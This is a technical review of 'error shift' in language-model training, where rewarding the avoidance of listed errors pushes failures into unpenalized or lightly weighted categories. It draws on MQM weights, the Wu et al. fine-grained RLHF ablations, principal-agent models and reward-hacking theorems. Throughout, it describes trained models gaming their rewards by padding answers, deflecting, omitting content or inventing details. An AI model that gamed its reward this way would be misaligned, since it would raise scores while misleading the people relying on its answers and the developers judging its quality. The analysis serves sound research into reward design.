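# Shifting of failures into unpenalized or lightly weighted error categories

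## Error lists as training signals, and what it means for errors to shift

Error shift is a side effect of training a language model to avoid a list of faults. The listed faults become rarer, while faults that the list omits or counts only lightly become more common. A model penalized for false statements may start to give vague or very short answers, and one penalized for straying off the subject may start to leave out things the reader needed. The score goes up in both cases, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the answers got better.

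Error lists entered training because long texts are hard to grade as a whole. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and developers turn those choices into a single score per answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, argued that a single score for a long answer doesn't show which part was bad or what was wrong with it. They had annotators mark stretches of text and label each with a type from a list of errors, called an error typology. Their typology had three categories: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable facts; and missing information. Annotators recorded missing information once for the whole answer because it can't be marked at a particular place in the text.

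### Scoring one short answer

Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and why it went up, and a model answers:

The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. It stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris. Millions of people visit the Louvre every year.

The tower opened in 1889, so the date is false. The sentence about the Louvre is true but irrelevant. The answer also omits the 1889 World's Fair, the reason for building the tower. An annotator would mark these three errors and give each a severity weight, the number of points deducted for it. If the false date and the missing fact are major errors at 5 points each, and the irrelevant sentence is a minor error at 1 point, the penalty is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 and the training score is −11.

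The 5 and the 1 come from translation, where the usual error typology is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give its default multipliers as 0, 1, 5 and 25. A neutral mark (0) records a mere preference. A minor error (1) has a limited effect on how usable or understandable the text is, a major error (5) affects this seriously, and a critical error (25) makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm. The total penalty is

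$$P=\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, s_j\, t_i$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of errors of type $i$ at severity $j$, $s_j$ is the severity multiplier, and $t_i$ is an optional extra weight for the type. In the worked example in *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), ten minor errors cost 10 points, and two major errors of a type with double weight cost 2 × 5 × 2 = 20, for a total of 30.

Nobody chose these weights with training in mind. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) held the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10, the value the MQM standard then recommended. They settled on 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking translation systems stably and being able to tell them apart. That is a sensible way to choose weights for a benchmark, but it gives little indication of how many small errors a reader would accept in exchange for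 one wrong fact. The scheme also gives a minor punctuation error a weight of only 0.1, and because annotators marked at most five errors per segment (roughly a sentence), a sixth error added no penalty.

### From marks to a reward

The model in training is called the policy, and the number that training pushes it to increase is the reward. Reinforcement learning connects the two in a loop: the policy writes an answer, a scoring program returns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that highly rewarded answers become more probable. People can't mark every answer in such a loop, so Wu and colleagues trained a separate small model for each error type to imitate the annotators. In slightly simplified notation, the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word) was

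$$r_t=\sum_{k} w_k R_{k,t}-\beta\,\log\frac{P_{\text{now}}(a_t)}{P_{\text{start}}(a_t)}$$

Here $R_{k,t}$ is the score from the model for error type $k$ if a stretch of text that it grades ends at token $t$, and zero otherwise. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

The last term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the probability the policy now gives a token with the probability the starting model gave it. A token that has become ten times as likely adds β × 2.3 to the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model and its sentences fluent. But it depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, so a drift towards vagueness is penalized as much as an equally large improvement.

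Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, used MQM severities as a reward. An automatic error marker, xCOMET, labelled the words of each translation, and each word received 0, −1, −5 or −25 depending on its label. On English-to-French translation, this hardly changed the automatic quality score COMET22, which was 86.01 before reinforcement learning and 85.97 after it. With a smoother scale (8 for a correct word, then 4, 2 and 1 for increasingly severe errors), the score reached 87.17. They attributed the difference to the abrupt jumps between the MQM values. This is only one comparison on one language pair, but it suggests that weights made for grading should be examined before they are used in training.

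A newer kind of list is the rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for one particular prompt. A judge, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not met (some papers say "verifier" for this judge). The simplest reward, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad s_k\in\{0,1\}$$

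A rubric for the Eiffel Tower question might give 5 points for the year 1889, 3 for the World's Fair and 2 for the location. The sample answer earns only the points for location, so its reward is 2/10 = 0.2. The Louvre sentence doesn't affect the reward because no criterion covers it. A rubric can also list faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which faults have negative weights and an answer earns their points by avoiding them. Any rule that combines many verdicts into one reward, such as this weighted share, is an aggregation.

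Precision is the share of an answer's content that belongs there, and recall is the share of all the content that should be in the answer that is actually included. Wu and colleagues treat relevance as precision and completeness as recall, and note that the two can conflict. Factual precision, a narrower measure, is the share of an answer's checkable claims that evidence supports. The sample answer makes roughly three such claims, and two are true (the location and the Louvre), so its factual precision is 2/3. Its detail level, the number of supported claims, is 2. Deleting the Louvre sentence improves the answer but lowers its factual precision to 1/2. An abstention such as "I don't know" makes no claims, so the designers have to decide what score it gets.

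### The two forms of error shift

Errors that count in the training score are listed errors, and the rest are unlisted. In an error shift, penalized errors fall while errors that are unlisted or carry little weight rise above their level before training.

In the simplest case, one kind of error carries no penalty. Suppose a list gives 5 penalty points for a false claim and 1 for an irrelevant sentence, but none for missing facts. The sample answer gets 6 points. After training, the model answers the same question with "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris," which gets 0. The false date and the irrelevant sentence are gone, but the answer now lacks both facts the question asked for, whereas the sample answer lacked one and got the other wrong. If the list also gave 5 points for each missing fact, the two answers would get 11 and 10, which is almost no improvement. A full and correct answer would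 also get 0 on the original list, so it would earn the same reward as the short one. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this as compression, in which a scoring rule maps very different behaviours to the same number. Why training may then settle on the short answer depends on how optimization works.

*Mending the Holes* (2026) describes a translation model whose only reward came from quality estimation, an automatic grade that needs no reference translation. The grade did not reflect whether the output was in the right language, so this error went unpenalized, and 92.43% of the trained model's translations were in the wrong language. The paper compares this model with models trained on other rewards, but calling the result a shift would also require the rate before training.

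In the other form, every error is on the list, but failures shift because some errors are weighted less than others. For example, an answer's only fault might be the date 1899, a major error at 5 points. After training, the model writes "towards the end of the century" instead of a year (vague, 1 point), adds remarks about the Louvre and the Seine (irrelevant, 1 point each) and mentions twice that the tower is in Paris (repetitive, 1 point). The penalty falls from 5 to 4 while the number of errors rises from one to four. In general, swapping one major error for $n$ minor ones lowers the penalty whenever $n$ is smaller than the major weight divided by the minor weight.

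How far this can go depends on whose weights one uses. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) gives a variant from the translation company Unbabel in which a critical error has a weight of only 10. The Directorate-General for Translation's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), an EU scoring guide, uses weights of 50, 150 and 1,500.

| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Most minor errors cheaper than one major | Most minor errors cheaper than one critical |
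|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lommel and colleagues (MQM default) | 1 | 5 | 25 | 4 | 24 |
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 5 | none | 4 | n/a |
| *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* | 1 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Directorate-General for Translation | 50 | 150 | 1,500 | 2 | 29 |

Under the EU weights, the swap in the example would raise the penalty from 150 points for one major error to 200 for four minor ones. Of the four schemes, however, the EU weights are the most permissive of swaps that remove a critical error.

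Such a swap can be a real improvement. Lommel and colleagues give the example of a client who tolerates ten minor errors or two major ones per 1,000 words. That client in effect counts one major error as five minor ones, and so should accept four minor errors in place of a major one. Swaps become a problem when the weights don't match what readers care about, or when the automatic judge misses many of the minor errors. Error shift therefore only partly overlaps with reward hacking, which means raising the reward while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

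### What error shift is not

A judge that misreads a criterion produces a different problem. If the rubric asks for the year 1889 and the judge accepts "the late 1880s", the judge has misapplied a correct criterion. A more careful judge would fix that, but not a fault that the rubric never mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues separate these failures by having strong judges grade the same answers with and without the rubric. To find misread criteria, they compare the training judge's verdicts with those of stronger judges who use the same rubric. To find gaps in the rubric, they also have judges choose between two answers without seeing it.

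An unlisted error may also be just as common after training as before. If the model left out the World's Fair in 40% of its answers before training and still does so in 40% afterwards, the list failed to fix the omission, but errors did not shift into that category. Readers can easily miss this when a paper reports only the trained model's results, because a high error rate after training looks the same whether or not training caused it.

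Designers also make some trade-offs knowingly. Wu and colleagues deliberately lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 to see the effect. Answers became about 46% longer and scored higher on facts and completeness but lower on relevance. They presented the weights as a way to adjust answers for users with different needs. The scores in such a case can look just like a swap of major errors for minor ones. The difference is that the designers knew what they were giving up and reported it, which a table of scores won't always show.

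### Comparing with the model before training

Testing for a shift means comparing the model's results in each error category before and after training. Comparing only with a better-trained model can mislead. Wu and colleagues repeated their training with one of the three error models removed each time. Without the completeness reward, the average completeness score still rose from 0.065 before training to 0.123, even though nothing in the reward directly encouraged completeness. The full training reached 0.266, so comparing only with that model would make the 0.123 look like a loss.

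Removing the factuality reward gave the opposite result. The share of sentences that passed the automatic factuality check fell from 0.735 before training to 0.640 after it, while the share of text that passed the relevance check rose from 0.514 to 0.716. As far as the automatic checks can be trusted, this is an error shift, because relevance errors, which were on the list, fell while factual errors, which were not, rose above their starting level. The factuality check agreed with human labels 77.8% of the time and the relevance check 69.6%, so small differences would mean little, but these are fairly large.

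The comparison is only fair if the same judges grade both models on the same questions, and it matters whether they report error rates or error counts. If training doubles the length of an answer and one sentence in ten is false both before and after, the error rate stays the same, but the answer contains twice as many false sentences.

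## Why optimizing a weighted list of errors can move errors to other categories

Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would focus on the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) used this dispute to introduce an economic model of a worker (the agent) who has several tasks, some easier for the employer (the principal) to measure than others. The model gives a condition under which the critics' fear is justified, and much the same condition helps predict when errors shift to other categories.

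### Dividing effort between two tasks

In the model, the agent bears a personal cost for effort, and the employer pays a wage that rises in proportion to measured results. The agent adds effort to each task until the pay for one more unit of effort equals its cost. That cost can depend on how much effort the agent puts into the other task.

A version with two tasks shows why this matters. Let $e_1$ be the effort that goes into avoiding false claims and $e_2$ the effort that goes into avoiding omissions, with pay of $w_1$ and $w_2$ per unit. The agent maximizes

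$$w_1e_1+w_2e_2-\left(\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2}+c\,e_1e_2\right)$$

Setting the derivative for each effort to zero gives $w_1=e_1+ce_2$ and $w_2=e_2+ce_1$. For $c$ between −1 and 1, and as long as both efforts come out positive, the solution is

$$e_1=\frac{w_1-cw_2}{1-c^2},\qquad e_2=\frac{w_2-cw_1}{1-c^2}$$

| $c$ | Efforts when pay is (1, 1) | Efforts when pay is (1.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 and 0.33 |
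| 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.50 and 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.67 and 2.33 |

The change in pay is the same in every row, but effort to avoid omissions halves in the first, doesn't change in the second and rises in the third. When $c$ is positive, the tasks conflict, as when a writer cuts doubtful sentences to avoid false claims but makes omissions more likely. When $c$ is negative, work on one task helps with the other, as when a writer checking the date of the Eiffel Tower's opening also comes across the World's Fair. Unequal weights therefore shift errors to another category only when avoiding one error makes the other harder to avoid.

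At $c=1$ only total effort affects the cost, so the agent puts all its effort into the better-paid task (efforts of 1.5 and 0 in the example). Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude from this case that if a building contractor's attention to detail is essential but impossible to measure, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, even though lateness is easy to measure.

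Applying the model to unlisted errors requires one more assumption, because an agent who works only for pay would never put effort into an unpaid task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers do some unrewarded teaching anyway. Language models, too, already avoid many errors before reinforcement learning because of their earlier training. The pay of (1, 1) can therefore represent the strength of existing habits, and the extra 0.5 can represent a new reward for avoiding false claims. With $c=0.5$, effort against omissions then falls from 0.67 before reinforcement learning to 0.33 after it, even though the weight on omissions has not changed.

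Their formula for the best rate of pay suggests how a designer might respond. Suppose that factual effort can be measured perfectly, effort to avoid omissions cannot be measured, and a unit of either is worth 1. The best reward for factual effort is then $1-c$, which is 0.5 if the two compete ($c=0.5$) and 1.5 if they help each other ($c=-0.5$). If they compete, some shift toward omissions remains even at the best rate, because the factual gain outweighs the loss from omissions.

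### Rewards that mention only some attributes

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compared reward functions with contracts, which leave things out partly because some terms cost too much to enforce. Reward functions leave out whatever engineers can't yet turn into a working reward. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyzed what happens when an AI system fully optimizes an incomplete reward like this.

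They describe the world by $L$ attributes, all of which a person values. The main assumptions are:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A constraint limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of the available room.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The reward rises with each attribute that it mentions, but it mentions only $J<L$ of them.
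- The system keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as it can get.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its lower bound, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise a mentioned one. That would increase the reward, so the state would not be final.

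Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the reward includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, optimization ends with those two at about 7.1 and the others at 0, which gives a utility of about 14.1.

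That loss is limited, and the first theorem doesn't guarantee that it occurs. A second theorem gives the condition under which the final utility can be arbitrarily low. The set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Roughly, raising one attribute forever must lose more utility through the other attributes than it gains. This typically happens when each further gain in an attribute brings less benefit or takes more room from the others. The unlimited loss doesn't apply literally to a single answer, because there is a limit to how much an answer can leave out.

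Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in reward is a real gain, provided the reward gives the mentioned attributes the same value as the person does. They admit that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes. The second is to update the reward at regular intervals so that it always includes the attributes that matter most, measured by the utility gained from a small increase divided by how much of the limited resources the increase uses. Each round then improves the outcome if the system changes the state only slightly between updates and never lowers an omitted attribute unless doing so increases the reward. Without that last condition, the worst case is so bad that the only safe choice is to switch the system off at once. Combining the two remedies, and applying them to the right pair of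 attributes in each round, leads to the best possible state.

A list can be complete and still have the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses Neth's criticism that the original model covers only rewards with missing attributes. In its version, the reward rises with every attribute that people value, but trades the attributes off at different rates than people do. Suppose people value $2a+b$, the reward is $a+2b$, and $a+b$ can't exceed 1. Optimizing the reward gives $a=0$ and $b=1$, which is worth 1 to people, while $a=1$ and $b=0$ would be worth 2.

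Their theorem describes the worst case on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. If the possible states are bounded, some reward of this kind leads to the frontier state that people like least. This is a mathematical counterpart of a shift into lightly weighted errors. But the theorem shows only that a sufficiently bad set of weights exists, and Cross and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to use one. A complete list at least ensures that optimization ends on the frontier, so any loss in one attribute comes with some gain in another.

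Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach directly to AI training. A fixed budget of effort is one of their axioms. Each quality gets an effective weight that mixes its reward weight $r_i$ with its true weight $w_i$, and dividing this by the true weight gives a "distortion index":

$$D_i=\lambda\frac{r_i}{w_i}+(1-\lambda)$$

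Here $\lambda$ is the degree to which the reward, rather than the designer's real goal, drives behaviour. For an unmeasured quality, the first term is zero, so its index is the lowest possible. Wang and Huang prove that such qualities get too little effort, and they propose computing the index before deployment to find the weak points.

But "too little" in their proof means less than the ideal allocation, not necessarily less than before training. The index also needs care because the paper claims that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its reward weight exceeds its true weight, which doesn't follow if the budget is fixed. For example, three qualities might be equally important, with $\lambda=0.5$, results that grow with the square root of effort, and reward weights of 1.2, 5 and none. The ideal is a third of the effort for each, but the model's equations give about 12%, 86%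 and 2%. The first quality gets less than its ideal share even though it is over-rewarded, so listed errors can get worse too.

### From effort to probability

None of these models fits a language model closely. A policy has no fixed stock of effort to divide among error types, and training can lower several error rates at once. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, completeness improved even without a reward for it, as if $c$ were negative, but factual accuracy fell when its reward was missing, as if $c$ were positive. They also found that their three rewards competed with one another. Wang and Huang accept that effort on one quality can improve a related, unmeasured one, as when better reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. A constraint on the possible states matters only when a model is near it, so a weak model may be able to improve in every category.

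Even the effort model's simplest prediction, that a higher weight on a task always means more effort on it, can fail. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to produce diagrams of business processes. A reward with extra weight on syntax left syntactic quality essentially unchanged (+0.001). For one model, Qwen, every weighted reward raised pragmatic quality and lowered syntactic quality, whichever quality had the extra weight.

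What training does change is the probability of each answer. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that would be optimal has a known form:

$$P_{\text{trained}}(y)\;\propto\;P_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) examines a reward that mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature, and finds that training amplifies both. It uses a formula that multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward. The ratio between the probabilities of two answers with the same reward therefore stays the same.

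This helps explain why training might settle on "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris" when a full, correct answer would score just as well. Suppose a model initially gives a full answer with a false date 60% of the time, a full and correct answer 10% of the time, and the short answer 30% of the time. The list penalizes false claims but not omissions. If training nearly eliminates the false answers, the other two keep their ratio of 1 to 3, so full, correct answers rise from 10% to 25% and omissions rise from 30% to 75%. Now suppose a better model starts with 10% false, 60% full and correct, and 30% short. After the same training, omissions rise only from 30% to 33%. The list is the same in both cases, but omissions rise less in the second because that model could already give full, correct answers more often.

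*The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves in general that if an alternative policy is also optimal under the training reward but does better on what the reward omits, the trained policy falls short of what people want. The proof doesn't determine which of the tied answers training will favor. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) offers a way to estimate this by treating the trained policy as the one closest to the starting model, in KL divergence, that satisfies the rubric at least a given share of the time. Under this assumption, answers that satisfy the rubric keep the same proportions relative to one another as in the starting model.

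It follows that a developer could look for trouble before training. The test is whether the unlisted error is more common among the starting model's high-scoring answers than among its answers as a whole. In the formula with the KL penalty, if $u$ is 1 for an answer with the unlisted error and 0 otherwise, then

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[u]}{d(1/\beta)}=\operatorname{Cov}(u,r)$$

As the KL penalty gets weaker, the unlisted error becomes more common if and only if answers that contain it tend to score higher. The covariance between the error and the score has the same role here as $c$ in the effort model. It can change sign as the policy changes, so an error that becomes less common early in the run may become more common later. Real training also only approximates the optimal policy.

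### How far training can move a model

The size of the shift depends on the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a model gives an answer with one major error (5 points) 80% of the time and a vague answer (1 point) 20% of the time. Under the formula, the share of vague answers rises to 23% with $\beta=20$ and to 65% with $\beta=2$. With the same 4-point advantage at $\beta=2$, an answer that started at one in 10,000 would still appear less than once in 1,000. Errors therefore tend to shift towards faults that the starting model already produces fairly often.

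Stopping optimization early limits the movement of errors in a similar way. *Rubric Dropout* cites an earlier finding that true quality rises, peaks and then declines as optimization continues. Stopping near the peak requires a measure of quality other than the reward, and an average quality score could miss a shift from one kind of error to another.

A KL penalty also has mathematical limits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the penalty is enough for good outcomes if errors in the reward are independent of true quality and light-tailed, so that very large errors are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn unlimited reward while hardly moving from the starting model. This failure can't occur with a rubric score between 0 and 1, because the score is bounded. Independence is the less plausible condition. The paper describes it as unlikely, and it fails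 whenever the same feature of an answer affects both a listed and an unlisted error.

However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that an inaccurate reward can improve training by scoring a mediocre answer too low. With an accurate reward, the policy may first concentrate on the mediocre answer and stay near it for an arbitrarily long time before finding a better one. Weights that look too harsh as a measure of quality may therefore be useful in training.

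### Length, caution and specificity

Simple features of an answer often affect several types of error at once. A longer answer can include more of the facts a reader needs, but also more false claims. A cautious answer makes fewer false claims but may not answer the question. A specific date can be wrong where "the late nineteenth century" would be right. Changing these features is also easier than learning new facts, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that rewarding all criteria equally favours those that are easiest to meet.

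Mahmoud and colleagues found that in rubric training, answers grew much longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. This finding is about the number of incorrect claims, not their share of all claims. Answers that met more of the criteria that required something to be present tended to be longer and to make more claims. There was no such pattern for criteria that required something to be absent.

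Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested caution and specificity in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, against two learned reward models, which were built on the same two families and couldn't check facts. Both rewards were overall preference scores rather than error lists, but they measured what each one favoured. The Qwen reward favoured confident details, while the Llama reward came to favour deflection, such as explaining how to look something up. After training, the researchers asked the models factual questions and questions about things that don't exist, such as invented laws and towns.

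| Model and reward | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, Qwen reward | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, Llama reward | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before training | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, Qwen reward | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, Llama reward | 98% | 30% |

Under the Llama reward, one fault became much rarer and another much more common than before training. The share of factual questions answered correctly also fell, from 41% to 21% for Qwen and from 35% to 2% for Llama. On ordinary prompts, however, average quality as scored by two stronger reward models mostly levelled off, falling no more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. The two results aren't directly comparable because the prompts were different, but together they suggest that average quality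 can stay steady while the kinds of error a model makes change greatly.

In the same experiment, sycophancy was unpenalized but didn't grow. Sycophancy here meant adopting a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and its rate stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting level in every pairing of model and reward. This fits the covariance condition, because sycophantic answers earned about the same reward as other answers. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

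## Long-form answers trained against three error types

A 2023 experiment by Wu and colleagues was an early direct test of error shift, though that wasn't its purpose. They trained a language model with rewards targeting three kinds of error, then dropped or reweighted the rewards one at a time and scored every version on all three.

### The data and the three rewards

The questions came from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. One example is "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" A full answer names two people, because Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden in July of that year. The model gets each question with Wikipedia passages and has to write an answer a few sentences long that includes the background a reader needs. Human-written answers average about 65 words. The resulting dataset, QA-Feedback, has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948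 for testing.

The policy was T5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters. Wu and colleagues first trained it to imitate 1,000 human-written answers, and this version is the starting model in all the comparisons below. Fifteen annotators then marked errors in its answers to the remaining training questions and the development questions. 76% of the stretches of text they marked were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and 24% were false or unverifiable. Three-quarters of the answers also left out information that was in the passages.

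Each of the three reward models graded a different unit of text.

| Error type | Unit graded | Reward per unit | Weight | Agreement between annotators | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence (split at commas and semicolons) | +1 or −1 | 0.3 | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 | 92% | 77.8% |
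| Missing information | Whole answer | A learned score | 0.3 | 85% | 70.9% |

For missing information, accuracy means how often the reward model picked the more complete of two answers. Summed over an answer with $m$ sub-sentences and $n$ sentences, and without the KL penalty, the reward is

$$R=0.3\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j+0.5\sum_{i=1}^{n}b_i+0.3\,c$$

Here $a_j$ is +1 if the relevance model detects no error in sub-sentence $j$ and −1 if it does, $b_i$ is defined the same way for factual errors in sentence $i$, and $c$ is the completeness score. Only differences between completeness scores matter, so a negative score doesn't mean anything by itself.

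### When extra text raises the reward

Suppose a reward model judges a piece of text clean with probability $p$. The policy gains $w$ with probability $p$ and loses $w$ with probability $1-p$, so on average the text is worth

$$wp-w(1-p)=w(2p-1)$$

Adding text therefore pays whenever $p$ is above one half, whether or not anyone needs the text.

On the development questions, 73.5% of the starting model's sentences passed the factuality check, so an average sentence added 0.5 × (2 × 0.735 − 1) = 0.235 to the reward. Only 51.4% of its sub-sentences passed the relevance check, so an average sub-sentence added 0.3 × 0.028, or less than 0.01. At the start of training, the factuality reward therefore favoured longer answers, while the relevance reward barely changed with length.

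Background copied from the passages is especially unlikely to be marked as a factual error. Wu and colleagues found that more than 80% of the factual errors marked by annotators were in direct answers to the question rather than in background. The factuality model also tended to make mistakes on sentences that heavily rephrased a passage instead of copying it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rewards interact. A copied background sentence has a 90% chance of passing the factuality check, and each of its two sub-sentences has a 20% chance of passing the relevance check. The sentence's expected factuality reward is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and its expected relevance penalty is 0.6 times the relevance weight for each sub-sentence.

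| Relevance weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of adding the sentence | +0.40 | +0.16 | +0.04 | −0.08 |

A small change in one weight is enough to make padding lower the reward instead of raising it. This ignores the KL penalty, which would be small here because the starting model already often copied from the passages.

The break-even point is one half because the reward and the penalty are equal. If clean text adds $a$ to the score and faulty text subtracts $b$, adding text raises the expected score when $p>b/(a+b)$, so a penalty four times the reward would raise the threshold to 0.8. If clean text adds nothing, as on a list that only deducts points, an empty answer gets the best possible score.

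The equal weights of 0.3 for relevance and completeness are also misleading, because the policy receives the relevance reward for every sub-sentence and the completeness reward only once. Turning one irrelevant sub-sentence into a relevant one adds 0.6 to the reward. The completeness score would have to rise by 2 to add as much, but its averages in all of the experiments below lie between −0.23 and 0.74. Individual answers vary more than averages do, but missing information was probably a lightly weighted error in practice.

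Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALaRM*, trained T5-large on the same data with the factuality reward alone. Its answers averaged 116.8 tokens, compared with 87.8 for a model trained on a general quality score. The share of sentences that passed the factuality check was almost the same (0.752 against 0.736), so most of the difference in factuality reward must have come from writing more sentences. Because this compares two trained models, it doesn't show how much either one's answers grew during training. It's also unclear whether the longer answers were worse. They scored lower on general quality (0.538 against 0.608), but GPT-3.5 Turbo rated them better in about 56% of the comparisons where it gave a consistent verdict.

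A newer reward penalizes padding directly. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores the claims in a long answer, then subtracts a penalty for low information density. A judge model sets the penalty by comparing the answer with a reference. A true but unnecessary sentence can therefore lower the reward.

### Removing one reward at a time

The table gives the full results of Wu and colleagues' removal experiment on the development questions. It also includes ROUGE, which measures how much a model answer's wording overlaps with a human-written answer. The figures in brackets are changes from the starting model.

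| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.1 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 (+0.002) | 0.825 (+0.090) | 0.266 (+0.201) | 44.3 (+1.2) | 102 (+5) |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 (−0.265) | 0.771 (+0.036) | 0.742 (+0.677) | 38.5 (−4.6) | 179 (+83) |
| No factuality reward | 0.716 (+0.202) | 0.640 (−0.095) | −0.177 (−0.242) | 43.2 (+0.1) | 78 (−19) |
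| No completeness reward | 0.565 (+0.051) | 0.799 (+0.064) | 0.123 (+0.058) | 43.6 (+0.5) | 94 (−3) |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the passages into its answers. Factuality and completeness improved, but the share of relevant text fell by more than half. This is a clear error shift, supported by a fall in ROUGE, which doesn't depend on the reward models. The average length was 179, close to the limit of 200 that Wu and colleagues set, so some answers might have been even longer without the limit.

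In this run, the share of sentences that failed the factuality check fell from 26.5% to 22.9%. But if sentences stayed about the same length, the answers had 1.85 times as many of them, so the average answer contained about 60% more failing sentences than before training.

Removing the factuality reward lowered both factuality and completeness, even though completeness was still rewarded. Errors therefore increased in one category that was no longer penalized and in another that was penalized only lightly. ROUGE hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that overall measure would have missed both increases.

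One question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground off Italy in 2012. The passages give only a total of about $2 billion for the whole disaster, including compensation, refloating, towing and scrapping. The model trained without the factuality reward gave this total as the cost of raising the ship, an answer that is direct, relevant and false. The model trained without the relevance reward described the stages of the salvage and gave the total cost twice. The model trained with all three rewards described the accident briefly and said correctly what the $2 billion covered.

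Of the three runs that each removed a reward, only the one without the completeness reward ended with every score at or above its starting level. So the policy in that run missed a gain, but its errors didn't shift to another category.

Training with all three rewards left relevance almost unchanged, even though one of the rewards targeted it. The average also hides changes during the run. Relevance rose quickly in the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness first fell and then rose. Stopping early would have produced a different mix of errors with the same penalized error types and weights.

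Dropping some rewards can even harm the quality that is still rewarded. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same three reward models, again with T5-large, to compare a policy trained only on factuality with policies that gave factuality most of the weight and split the rest between the other two rewards. The policies trained on mixed rewards scored better on factuality. The policy trained on factuality alone moved away from the starting model faster, and its training had to stop sooner. The paper suggests that several reward models can correct one another's mistakes. If so, penalizing an additional error type need not worsen performance on those already penalized.

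### Changing the weight on relevance

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues kept all three rewards and changed only the relevance weight. These scores are from the test questions, so the starting values differ slightly from those above.

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | not given |
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
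| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

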